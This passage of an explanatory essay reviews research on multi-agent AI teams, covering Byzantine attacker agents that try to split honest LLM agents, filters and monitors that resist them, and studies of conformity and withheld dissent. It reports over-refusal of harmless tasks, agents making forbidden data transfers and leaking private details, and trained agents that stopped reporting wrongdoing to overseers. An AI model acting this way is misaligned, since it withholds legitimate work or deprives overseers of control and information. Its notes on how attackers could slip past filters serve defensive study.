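Giving each agent a second link to the other group solves the problem. An agent in the first group now hears 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, discards one of the 1s and keeps the other. It moves to 0.2, just as it did with one link and no filter, and the whole group reaches 0.5 at the same speed. LeBlanc and colleagues show that this network tolerates one malicious agent anywhere in it. The network freezes again if $F=2$, because each agent then discards both values from the other group.

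The local rule causes the failure in the one-link network, since the classical limits allow a more elaborate method to cope there even with one Byzantine agent. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) calls the stronger requirement on the graph "the price to be paid" for a rule that agents can actually compute. For a designer, this mostly means adding links and messages.

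Checking whether an existing network is robust enough is also hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for large networks in general. They also show that random graphs usually become robust at about the density at which they become comparably well connected, so networks that are well connected but not robust are unusual among them. Still, a company that organizes its agents into tightly linked departments with a few liaison links would be building a network much like these. Building robustness in from the start is safer. Zhang and Sundaram begin with a small $r$-robust network and link each new agent to at least $r$ existing ones, which keeps the network $r$-robust as it grows.

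Extra links can do harm if $F$ is too low. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 robots, two of them uncooperative, with $F=1$. On a sparse graph that linked each robot to those in adjoining areas, the cooperative robots agreed on a safe value. On a denser graph that also linked each robot to its neighbors' neighbors, the group drifted to the value of one of the uncooperative robots, probably because more of the cooperative robots now heard from both. A low $F$ therefore risks a takeover, but raising it too far risks splitting the group. This is the familiar trade-off between false blocks and missed harms, with a single setting applied to every link in the network.

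### A test with language models

Theorems about averaging apply only loosely to language models, which can change their value to any number. Berdoz and colleagues found that language-model agents often failed to agree even when all of them were honest. In 600 runs with models from the Qwen3 family, only 41.6% ended in a valid consensus, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Agreement became even rarer when they added Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. These attackers mostly kept the group talking until time ran out, and rarely steered it to a bad value.

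That study is also evidence against general caution as a remedy. Telling agents running the larger model that Byzantine agents might be present, when none were, lowered the rate of valid consensus from 75.4% to 59.1%. The warning gave the agents a reason to be suspicious but no rule for deciding what to discard.

Anand and Pappas supplied the rule. They used 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked them to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent received only the previous round's proposals and had instructions to move towards the bulk of them. The Byzantine agents also ran on language models, with instructions to split the honest agents by pushing some proposals high and others low. They had no information about any filter. A run counted as a success only if all 15 honest agents ended with exactly the same number.

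In the main experiment every agent heard every other, and the number of Byzantine agents varied, with 30 runs per setting. By the classical limit, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones. Without a filter, the success rate fell steadily as attackers joined, and it fell well before that limit. Shorter tests at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, show the size of the problem:

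| Temperature | No Byzantine agents, unfiltered | Two, unfiltered | Two, filtered | Four, unfiltered | Four, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More rounds didn't help the unfiltered agents. With six Byzantine agents, none of the runs succeeded after 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With nine, one run in ten succeeded after 10 rounds and none after 20 or 30.

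The filter in this experiment was a simpler variant of W-MSR. Before the model read the proposals, an ordinary program removed the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest, regardless of the agent's own value. In the main experiment, with $f$ set to the true number of attackers, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there even beyond the classical limit. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the limit means only that some attacker could defeat the group. Their attackers pushed towards the ends of the scale, where the filter removes values automatically, and they concede that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range might evade it. Each attacker also sent the same proposal to all its neighbors, so the experiment tested the filter against malicious attackers, the weaker kind.

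A second experiment used a graph with fewer links. A check of every possible partition of the agents confirmed that this graph met the theoretical condition for up to four Byzantine agents but not five. Unfiltered agents usually reached agreement when there were four or fewer Byzantine agents and did worse when there were more. Filtered agents did at least as well within the guaranteed range, but the filter added little.

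Anand and Pappas suggest that filtering helps less where the graph is already robust. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the filter helped most on the fully linked graph, which is the most robust graph under that theory. Another possible explanation for the difference is that every honest agent hears every attacker on the fully linked graph, but may hear only a few on a sparser one.

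### Why over-filtering did no harm

A designer rarely knows how many agents are faulty. Anand and Pappas therefore fixed the filter at $f=6$ on the fully linked graph and varied the true number of Byzantine agents, with only ten runs per setting:

| Byzantine agents present | Agreement without a filter | Agreement with a filter that assumed six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
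| 4 | 20% | 100% |

In the first row, with no attacker, the filter discarded 12 honest proposals in every round, yet the agents agreed more often. This seems to contradict the eight-agent example, where discarding one honest value per agent prevented agreement.

Anand and Pappas observe that the surviving honest values were tightly clustered. The filter produced much of this clustering by leaving every agent with nearly the same few numbers to read. Suppose the 15 proposals are 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 44. Since every agent hears every other, after the trim they all read two or three numbers from the middle of the list, between 20 and 26. The range has shrunk from 42 to 6 before any model writes a response, so agents instructed to move towards the bulk have little left to disagree about.

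The difference from the eight-agent case comes from the graph, which decides the outcome under either filter. If all eight agents are linked to one another and everything else stays the same, including W-MSR with $F=1$, an agent at 0 receives three 0s and four 1s. It discards one of the 1s, averages the rest with its own 0 and moves to 3/7. An agent at 1 moves to 4/7. The gap shrinks to 1/7 in one round, and the group soon agrees. If the original eight-agent network uses the simpler filter instead, an agent in the first group receives 0, 0, 0 and 1. It drops the highest and the lowest, which leaves two 0s, so it stays at 0.

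In theory, a fully linked network of 15 honest agents is 8-robust, so W-MSR could discard up to seven values on each side without any risk of a permanent split. The test with $f=6$ is within that limit. Anand and Pappas did not test an overestimated $f$ on the sparser graph, where it always matched the true number of attackers. Their result is good evidence that over-filtering is harmless when every agent hears every other agent, but it provides very little evidence about a team organized in clusters.

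### From numbers to facts and answers

Much of what agents tell one another can't be averaged. For facts, Zhang and Sundaram analyze a different filter, which earlier researchers had proposed. An agent accepts a fact if it hears it directly from the source, or if at least $F+1$ neighbors report it in identical form. If the source is honest and at most $F$ of an agent's neighbors are liars, the agent will never accept a false version. But the filter can also block true facts. In the pool team with $F=1$, Planner would accept a hazard warning from Finder. Checker would hear the warning only from Planner and would ignore it, because it needs two matching reports, so the warning would never reach Actor.

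*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* includes a variant for written answers in which an agent may discard up to $F$ neighbors, and only those whose answers it scores below its own. The paper proves that on an $(F+1)$-robust graph, at least one agent still has a path to every other agent after this discarding, so the group can't split into isolated parts.

The experiments used seven agents, with $F=3$. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, four stronger agents worked with two weaker ones and one attacker. Over six rounds on the sparsest graph, the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 43% to 60% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 71%. In a harder test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Their accuracy was 100% before they communicated and 93% afterwards. Under an earlier method, which relies on each sender's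 reported confidence, it fell to 10%.

That result strongly favors filtering over misplaced trust, although four agents that already had every answer would have done better without talking. The experiments also don't include a version in which the agents read everything, so they don't isolate what the filter contributes. The scoring also depends on the agent doing it, and the paper acknowledges that an overconfident agent may give its correct neighbors low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

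All these guarantees depend on a limit to how many values an agent discards. A W-MSR agent discards at most $F$ values above its own and $F$ below, so a designer can compensate by adding links. An agent that refuses messages because of their content has no such limit, so extra links don't help it on a topic it blocks.

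## The argument that crude refusal, not safety, causes the loss

Suppose Planner sends Checker one message with three parts: the week's dose of acid, a warning to store the acid away from the chlorine, and a request to pay the supplier's deposit into a new account. Only the payment request is suspicious. If Checker can only accept or refuse the whole message, it must either risk the deposit or lose the dose and the warning. Handling each part separately would let it pass on the dose and the warning and query the payment. Supporters of the third view think most of the losses people blame on safety come from filters that are too coarse in this way.

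### Three conditions in place of one score

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* makes this case most fully. It distinguishes harmful text from harmful actions. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, so withholding the text prevents the harm. A command to delete a customer's account may be routine or disastrous, depending on who ordered it and what the customer allowed, and neither fact appears in the command. A model that learns from examples of dangerous requests therefore learns mostly to react to wording. The paper cites tests in which models with extra training against attacks failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, before they had read anything from outside. The same models without that training failed 3% of the time.

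The paper proposes that a safe action should satisfy three conditions at once:

- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- **Restraint:** the action uses no more authority than the user granted.
- **Resistance:** the action does not carry out a malicious request or an instruction that an attacker planted in outside material.

If $C$, $R$ and $B$ stand for the three conditions, each equal to 1 when an action $a$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the overall score is

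$$S^*(a) = C(a) \times R(a) \times B(a).$$

The usual tests record only whether the request was harmful and whether the agent refused it, so they can't detect a lack of restraint. Actor might buy the chlorine with a card limited to one supplier or with a login that opens the pool's whole bank account, and either way it gets full marks for complying with a harmless request. The tests also use a single yes-or-no record of refusal to measure both competence and resistance, so an agent can appear more resistant only by doing less work. The paper concludes that the "alignment tax", the usefulness a model loses through safety training, is "an artifact, not a price".

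This argument is clearly right in part. With separate scores, an agent that refuses a useful task fails on competence, while one that does the task within its limits passes on every score, so the definitions don't require a team to give up useful work. But competence and restraint sometimes conflict. If the week's chemicals cost $300 and the team may spend only $200, no purchase satisfies both. Actor has to ask the pool's manager, and the delay is a loss caused by safety, however it is scored.

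The argument also applies better to actions than to information. The paper accepts refusal as the right tool when the text itself is harmful, and many messages between agents are only text. An explanation of how acid and chlorine react might be a warning to Actor or a recipe for somebody else, and limits on spending or file access don't help Checker decide which it is.

### What remains when the filter is unsure

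A filter can pick out the action that meets all three conditions only if it knows what the user allowed and where each instruction came from. When it has to guess, some loss remains. The earlier figures for Checker show how much a finer filter can save. A missed harm costs the team 100 points and a false block costs it 10. Now suppose, again as an invented example, that Checker can also narrow a message by keeping its quantities and warnings and dropping everything else. Narrowing removes 95% of the harm from a harmful message and 20% of the value from a harmless one. If $p$ is the chance that the message is harmful, the expected loss from narrowing it is

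$$5p + 2(1-p).$$

| Chance that the message is harmful | Expected loss if Checker lets it through | If Checker blocks it | If Checker narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 9% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

Narrowing is best when the chance of harm is between about 2% and 62%. At 9%, where letting the message through and blocking it are almost equally bad, narrowing cuts the loss by three quarters. Above 62%, a flat refusal is best. The loss disappears only if narrowing removes all the harm and none of the value, or if Checker knows for certain which messages are harmful.

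So the loss in coordination shrinks, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't disappear. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* itself lists acceptable false-block rates among its open problems, along with how to track an instruction's trustworthiness after it passes through several tools.

### Narrower answers and stated reasons

The paper's preferred way to narrow an action is least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should get only the authority its task requires. A separate program keeps a record of what the user granted, compares each action the model proposes with that record, and then permits the action, narrows it or refers it to a person. Because the check happens outside the model, the model doesn't have to guess from wording whether an action is allowed. The travel filters of Abdelnabi and colleagues did something similar for messages by blurring private details.

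Asking the model to do the narrowing itself is less dependable. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated communities whose members had different rights to one another's information. In one test, two agent systems running on the same model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, were told at the start to respect those boundaries and to finish legitimate tasks by replacing protected details with general descriptions. Across 208 scenarios, the instruction reduced privacy violations by one system, OpenClaw, from 82.69% to 58.65%, while its completion of legitimate tasks rose from 91.35% to 94.71%. The other, Hermes, also completed more legitimate tasks (100%, up from 98.56%), but its violations stayed at 96.15%.

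Neither system became less useful, which is what we would expect if the third view is right. But Hermes became no safer, and OpenClaw still leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, so the test can't show how much usefulness would be lost with effective protection. In some of its refusals, OpenClaw repeated the details it was meant to withhold. The researchers conclude that reminders can't replace a check on authorization before an agent writes, shares or passes on information.

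A filter can also return a message with a reason, so that the sender can fix it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, built a system called WaltzRL that does this. One agent drafts an answer to a user. If a second agent judges the draft unsafe or needlessly unhelpful, it explains what to change, and the first agent revises the draft. During training, the first agent earns a reward only for an answer that is safe and free of needless refusal. The second agent earns its main reward when its advice improves the answer, and loses points when the advice makes the answer worse.

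Both agents started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On one set of adversarial prompts, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and on one set of harmless but alarming prompts, needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Averages over all the test sets allow a comparison with other methods:

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
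| Original model, with a safeguard model that blocks unsafe content | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Original model, told the correct verdict in a stock sentence | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| One model trained alone to avoid both errors | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The blocking safeguard made the model safer but less helpful, the familiar trade-off. The stock sentence always contained the right verdict, yet needless refusals stayed at more than twice WaltzRL's rate, so a specific explanation seems to matter. Results from the model trained alone show that penalizing needless refusals during training can produce most of the drop in them, without a second agent. The conversation between agents adds more to safety.

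WaltzRL still has some trade-off between needless refusals and unsafe answers. When the researchers rewarded the second agent for the quality of the revised answer instead of its improvement over the draft, needless refusals fell slightly further, to 6.7%, but unsafe answers rose to 8.4%. WaltzRL also uses only two agents to answer a user, and they revised each draft at most once. A reason passed through a chain of ten agents may be harder to use.

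### Checking where a message came from

Many instructions are dangerous only because of where they come from. A request for the pool's card details is normal when it comes from the manager but alarming when it comes from a supplier's web page. A filter that checks origins therefore records each item's source and permissions, and checks that record before an agent acts.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested such a guard in a simulated office. A planning agent held a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. A colleague could do the job, but an outside specialist offered a higher payoff and could receive the file only after approval or an authorized removal of sensitive content. The guard kept a permanent record of the file's original restrictions and any legitimate changes to them. When it blocked a forbidden transfer, the planning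 agent stayed in control and could try something else, within a limit of six actions.

Each condition had 384 episodes, spread over four language models:

| Rules in force | Violations that took effect | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Detailed written rule, no guard | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Guard that checks origins | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

The guard blocked forbidden attempts in 51 episodes, and 44 of those still ended with the task completed safely. A block therefore does not have to end the task if the agent has another way to complete it and a chance to try. In the earlier chain of ten handoffs, by contrast, every block ended the task.

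The completion figures suggest that the guard doesn't reduce completion and may even raise it, but they count a task as complete only if nobody broke a rule. Most of the 46 violations, and perhaps all, were transfers that finished the job in a forbidden way. Including them would put completion without rules at about 98%, some three points above the rate with the guard. X also reports a combined score, the value of the work minus the friction of getting it done, which fell from 7.5 without rules to 6.8 with the guard. That score depends on weights the researcher chose. Most owners of a confidential file would accept this small loss of value to avoid every violation.

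The written rule did just as well in this setting, and under it the agents never attempted a violation. The guard's advantage is that it doesn't rely on the model to obey, but it does need its permanent record. A simpler guard without that record let 22 violations through. Zero violations in 384 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The tasks were synthetic, and only the planning agent made decisions, so the experiment tests recovery by one agent more than coordination among several.

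### Judging the whole workflow

Checking one message at a time can also miss harm that no single message reveals. For example, one agent could read a private document, a second could summarize it and a third could email the summary to a stranger. A cautious filter could block this by refusing all three kinds of step, but then the team couldn't read, summarize or email anything.

SafeFlow, a system that Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, describe, postpones the decision. It works as follows:

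1. It labels the risks in the original request, such as access to private data.
2. It copies those labels onto every later message, summary and delegated task that draws on the labeled material.
3. Agents carry out low-risk or reversible steps immediately, but SafeFlow holds back irreversible ones, such as sending an email outside the organization or deleting a file.
4. A final check looks at the whole chain from source to action. It releases the action only if the task requires it and the recipient or target is authorized.

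Language models do some of the labeling and reconstruct what happened at each step, and fixed rules make the final decision. Dai and colleagues compared SafeFlow with three earlier defenses, GuardAgent, AegisLLM and AutoDefense, which inspect the prompt or the next action. These are the averages over four sets of tasks:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | False positives |
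|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| AutoDefense | 45.7% | 80.5% | 16.7% |
| AegisLLM | 30.0% | 85.9% | 10.5% |
| GuardAgent | 27.5% | 86.5% | 9.9% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% | 90.6% | 5.9% |

SafeFlow's results are probably the best single piece of evidence for the third view. It stopped more attacks than the other defenses and lost less useful work, so the losses under those defenses weren't an unavoidable result of their safety. But SafeFlow's completion rate on harmless tasks was still between four and five percentage points lower than the undefended team's, and its false positives were about four times as common. Dai and colleagues scored attacks and harmless tasks separately, so that gap can't come from combining them into one score.

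Using more detailed labels, with 14 kinds instead of 7, cut successful attacks from 12.7% to 8.9% but raised false positives from 5.9% to 7.4%. The tested workflows had between 3 and 10 steps, and the check added about nine seconds to each harmful workflow. Longer workflows could be delayed more, especially if many actions depend on an earlier one that SafeFlow is holding back.

### Isolating one agent and warning the rest

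If one agent has clearly gone wrong, the others don't need to become suspicious of everybody. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads the team's messages after every round. Its graph neural network, a program that learns from the pattern of links between agents as well as from what they write, estimates the chance that each agent is under attack. The monitor then cuts the suspects' outgoing links for the next round, so the suspects can still listen while the other agents keep talking.

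In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents that answered common-sense questions, the attackers' success rate rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds without the monitor and ended at 27.5% with it. The monitor stopped the error from spreading but did little to reduce the initial error. Wrongly flagging an agent is more serious than wrongly flagging a single message, because the team loses everything that agent knows. If the monitor wrongly flagged Planner, Finder's facts would no longer reach Checker.

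Warning peers is gentler. Checker can refuse the request to change the supplier's bank account and tell the others which line to ignore, so that they keep using the rest of the page. The warning should be specific, because the general warning in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues made honest agents agree less often. A team also needs some protection against false warnings, such as the earlier rule that requires matching reports from several agents. Memory "vaccines", which a later section covers, put examples of safe handling into agents' memories in advance.

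### Training the group together

Designers could also train the agents as a team and see whether they learn to cooperate without becoming less safe. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this in *Avalon-M1* with a model that acts as an organization of up to nine agents. One agent takes the role of chief executive and hires the others, and they share files and a message board. All run on the same model, and training rewards them for the group's result without measuring each agent's contribution.

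The group's average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training tasks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, while its refusal of harmful acts hardly changed. In one scenario, none of the 2,400 agents revoked a human committee's control, though they could have. At least 99% refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage, and none joined a simulated cyberattack, even when other agents pressed them to. A model can therefore get better at teamwork while still refusing clearly harmful requests. However, these were flagrant cases, and the safety tests did not measure how often agents refused harmless requests.

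Cooperation did not improve everywhere either. In a stag hunt, a game in which agents earn more if enough of them choose the risky joint option, the share choosing it fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff.

The agents also told outsiders less. Early in training, every run of the committee scenario included a report to an independent inspector, but later no more than 7% of runs included either such a report or a petition to the committee. In the cyberattack scenario, reports to the people running the evaluation fell from 77% of runs to none. Reports about the falsified document also fell but later largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training didn't reward it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. An agent that refuses and stays silent avoids doing harm itself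 but doesn't alert the people who could stop the others.

### Agents with different owners

The main objection to the third view is that its better filters have requirements many teams can't meet. The guard needs a tamper-proof record of origins, SafeFlow needs access to the whole workflow, and G-Safeguard needs every message and the full map of links. WaltzRL and Avalon-M1 need the right to train all the agents. A company that runs its own agents can meet all these requirements.

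Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: a single organization governs every agent, several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet over public infrastructure with nobody in charge. With each step away from a single owner, the deploying organization can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself. The pool's owner can't inspect or retrain the supplier's agent.

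When SafeFlow could use only local evidence to reconstruct each step, 25.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.4% when it could use all the upstream evidence. The team completed about as many harmless tasks in both cases. The partial view therefore reduced the team's safety more than its usefulness, and left it about as exposed to attacks as GuardAgent did. SafeFlow can still hold back a harmless action when it lacks information about who may receive what.

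Training only one agent had the opposite effect. When the WaltzRL researchers trained the agent that gives feedback but not the one that answers, unsafe answers rose slightly, from 3.7% to 5.1%, and needless refusals nearly doubled, from 7.6% to 14.2%. An owner who can train its own agent but not its partner's is in roughly the same position.

Records of permission also go out of date. The CoSec researchers classified 795 failures that followed a change in a community's membership, roles or structure. In about 30% of them, an agent continued a job or plan from before the change, and in another 19% it relied on a withdrawn permission. Such errors will probably be more common when several organizations each keep their own records.

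Narrowing a message or explaining a refusal takes much less cooperation. The travel filters worked against outside agents that their designers didn't control, and any agent can write down why it refused. These may be the only alternatives to flat refusal that a team with several owners can adopt without first agreeing on shared records.

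## The argument that less coordination can be safer and more accurate

The first three views treat lost coordination as a drawback, even when it provides protection. On the fourth view, it can be a benefit in itself. This view combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that agents that influence one another strongly can all settle on the same wrong answer. The second is that agents that work well together can carry out a harmful plan that none of them could have managed alone. Weaker coordination might help with either problem, but a filter that stops a group from copying an error won't necessarily stop it from organizing an attack.

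### Losing a correct majority

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 84% of the time, because three or more agents are seldom wrong together. If four of the agents copy the fifth, they agree perfectly but are right only 70% of the time. Independent voting lowers accuracy, however, when each agent is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time, and the group would do better if the agents with the right answer persuaded the others.

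Discussion can also shrink a correct majority. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) ran 1,414 discussions of climate claims among 32 agents on Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent started on an assigned side. In each of eight rounds, the agents wrote short messages for their current side, read some of the others' messages and gave a quick verdict. A side won if at least 60% of the agents ended on it. When 24 of the 32 agents started on the correct side, it won only 28–45% of the discussions, depending on how many messages each agent read.

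Agents still often reached a wrong consensus when they read fewer messages, so reading too much was not the only problem. Fukushima had predicted from tests of single agents that a wrong consensus would become impossible once each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. But in discussions that began with at most eight correct agents, cutting the average from about ten messages to about four lowered the rate of wrong consensus only from 98% to 75%.

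The main cause was the wording of the claims. All four claims in the main experiment were false, and this model tends to affirm whatever a claim asserts. When Fukushima reworded the claims so that affirming them was correct, the groups still affirmed them, and 98–100% of the agents finished on the correct side. A version of the model without its refusal behavior showed the same tendency, so it doesn't seem to come mainly from safety training.

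Other models behaved differently. Groups of Qwen3 8B agents had tipping points that Fukushima could calculate from single-agent tests. On one claim, the groups reached the correct answer at most 30% of the time when 62.5% or fewer of their agents started out correct, and at least 90% of the time when 87.5% started out correct. Single-agent tests of the larger Llama 3.3 70B did not detect the affirming tendency, but Fukushima ran no group discussions with that model. The 28–45% result is therefore good evidence that discussion can spread a bias the agents share, but not that reading fewer messages prevents the spread.

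### Stuck on the other side

Conformity can also hold a group to an opinion that its members would not normally choose. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as cats or dogs, or renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, one agent in a group of 50 saw a list of the others' opinions, without any reasons, and chose between the two.

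Let $m$ be the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right],$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and $h$ measures its own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the group always returns to the side its members favor. If $\beta$ is larger, the group can get stuck on the other side whenever the size of $h$ is below

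$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta=2$, this limit is about 0.27. In an invented example with $h=0.2$, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group already holds the second opinion, the same agent picks the first only 8% of the time, and the group settles with about 94% of its members holding the second opinion, even though they favor the first. With $h=0.4$, the group would return to the first opinion.

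For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the region where groups can get stuck, as did about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. On one pair, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion switched a group of 50 to the other side, where it stayed after they left. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

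De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state misalignment, but they mean only that the group opposes its own default opinion. Although a choice between cats and dogs has no correct answer, a group whose default opinion is correct could presumably get stuck on a wrong one in the same way.

A filter that drops messages at random would do little about this, because the balance of opinion among the remaining messages would be about the same. To help, a filter would have to make agents follow the majority less closely or stop a few senders from looking like many. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often can look like a majority.

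### Fewer messages, but not none

*The Cost of Consensus* gives more direct evidence that less communication can improve accuracy. Its simulated search team did better after a gate cut the team's messages by about 99%. Each of the four agents kept a list of probabilities for where the target might be. When they broadcast their beliefs at every step, an early mistake could return to its sender as apparent confirmation from the others. The gate broke this loop by letting an agent transmit only when its uncertainty had changed substantially.

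The table compares the methods when messages arrived without loss or delay:

| What agents sent | Success if two agents had to reach the target | Success if all four had to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 2% |
| Best guess, at every step | 39% | 39% |
| Summary of beliefs, at every step | 64% | 61% |
| Summary of beliefs, after a substantial change | 73% | 70% |

The gate also changed how the team failed. With constant belief messages and two agents required, about 99% of failed searches ended with the agents in close agreement. With the gate, only 6% did, so an observer could more easily tell that something was wrong. But the silent team almost never got all four agents to the target. The results favor sending new information without repeating it.

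Madin, Lawry and Hunt found a similar middle ground in *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* (2023). They simulated eight robots patrolling a building for an hour to look for one suspicious signal. The robots' sensors gave a wrong reading up to 20% of the time. Robots that came within five meters of each other merged their beliefs. If one believed the signal was at some place and the other believed it wasn't, both became uncertain.

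The simulations compared ten existing patrol methods, some of which brought the robots together much more often than others. Groups with higher algebraic connectivity tended to reach an accurate consensus faster, but they could also spread false alarms. With a 5% sensor error rate, one highly connected method averaged about six false alarms per run, while a weakly connected one averaged far less than one. Madin and colleagues concluded that methods with intermediate connectivity were "the best all-rounders".

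That verdict depends partly on how often the robots revisited each place. The two methods singled out left a place unvisited for about 60 seconds on average, compared with 100 seconds or more for the highly connected ones. When the methods were scored on accuracy alone, a highly connected method came first or second at every error rate, and the two least connected methods always came last. The simulations are therefore clearer evidence against too little contact than against too much. The methods also sent robots along different routes, so connectivity may not explain all the differences in accuracy.

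### Dissent that nobody hears

Whether losing a message helps or hurts depends on what it contained. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the loss of one important kind of message, disagreement with the majority. An agent in this model privately holds one answer but publicly states the majority's, rather than falling silent or refusing on safety grounds.

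Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, either of which may be right or wrong. A round works as follows:

1. The agent looks at the statements of $q$ others and finds the majority answer.
2. If the majority agrees with its belief, it states that belief. If not, it withholds its belief with probability $c$ and states the majority answer.
3. An agent that has withheld its belief adopts the majority answer as its own with probability $a$.
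4. An agent that has stated its own belief may reconsider. The chance is $\rho$ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. When it reconsiders, it arrives at the right answer with probability $r$.

To see when a wrong consensus can be undone, suppose all but a few agents in a large group are wrong. Each agent that is right sees a wrong majority. The probability that it withholds its belief and then loses it is $ca$. It speaks up with probability $1-c$, but since everyone it hears disagrees, it may reconsider and get the answer wrong. The probability that it speaks up and then loses the right answer is $(1-c)\rho(1-r)$.

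Speaking up also brings gains. On average, $q$ others see the statement. Each of them reconsiders with probability $\rho/q$ and then finds the right answer with probability $r$, so the agent wins over $(1-c)\rho r$ others on average. Subtracting the loss from speaking up leaves a net gain of $(1-c)\gamma$, where $\gamma = \rho(2r-1)$. The correct minority grows only if this exceeds $ca$, which means that the withholding rate must be below

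$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

The paper's illustrative values, $a=0.5$, $\rho=1$ and $r=0.8$, give $\gamma=0.6$ and a critical withholding rate of about 55%. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the net gain from speaking up is 0.36 and the loss from withholding is 0.20, so a few correct agents can shift the group to the right answer. At 70%, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35. The few correct agents then lose their answer faster than they can spread it, and the wrong consensus becomes permanent.

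Above the critical rate, a group can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start with it. The critical rate also depends on whether agents who withhold come to believe the answers they repeat. If they never do, $a$ is zero and the critical rate rises to 1, so the group can undo a wrong consensus at any lower rate of withholding. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, the group can't recover even when no one withholds.

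Mansuri and colleagues tested these predictions with nine language models. In the main task, a panel of five agents chose between two job candidates. A briefing that everyone read favored the weaker candidate, and only the agents' private notes, taken together, showed that the other was stronger. In each of three rounds, every agent announced a choice and could share one note. In a separate question, the researchers then asked each agent for its private answer, which the others never saw.

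Before the discussion, some panels were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some got no extra instruction, and others were told that the team valued agreement. Agents withheld dissent more often as the pressure to agree increased. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its critical rate, the less discussion improved accuracy. The same pattern held on two of three outside benchmarks but was unclear on the third, whose questions require several facts.

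To test cause and effect, the researchers then controlled what agents running on four models said publicly. When they replaced every statement with the majority answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they published every agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o mini gained, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched.

So encouraging agents to speak up solves only part of the problem. Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but they were quicker to adopt the majority answer privately and tended to share notes that supported their own choice. In all six models tested both with and without reasoning, discussion helped more when reasoning was off (or, for one model, at its lowest setting).

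The model is better at ranking teams than at predicting how often they recover from a wrong majority. It underestimates recovery because it leaves out the effect of new evidence. Its measure of withholding also includes agents that changed their minds for good reasons, and an agent's answer to a private question may not reveal a stable belief.

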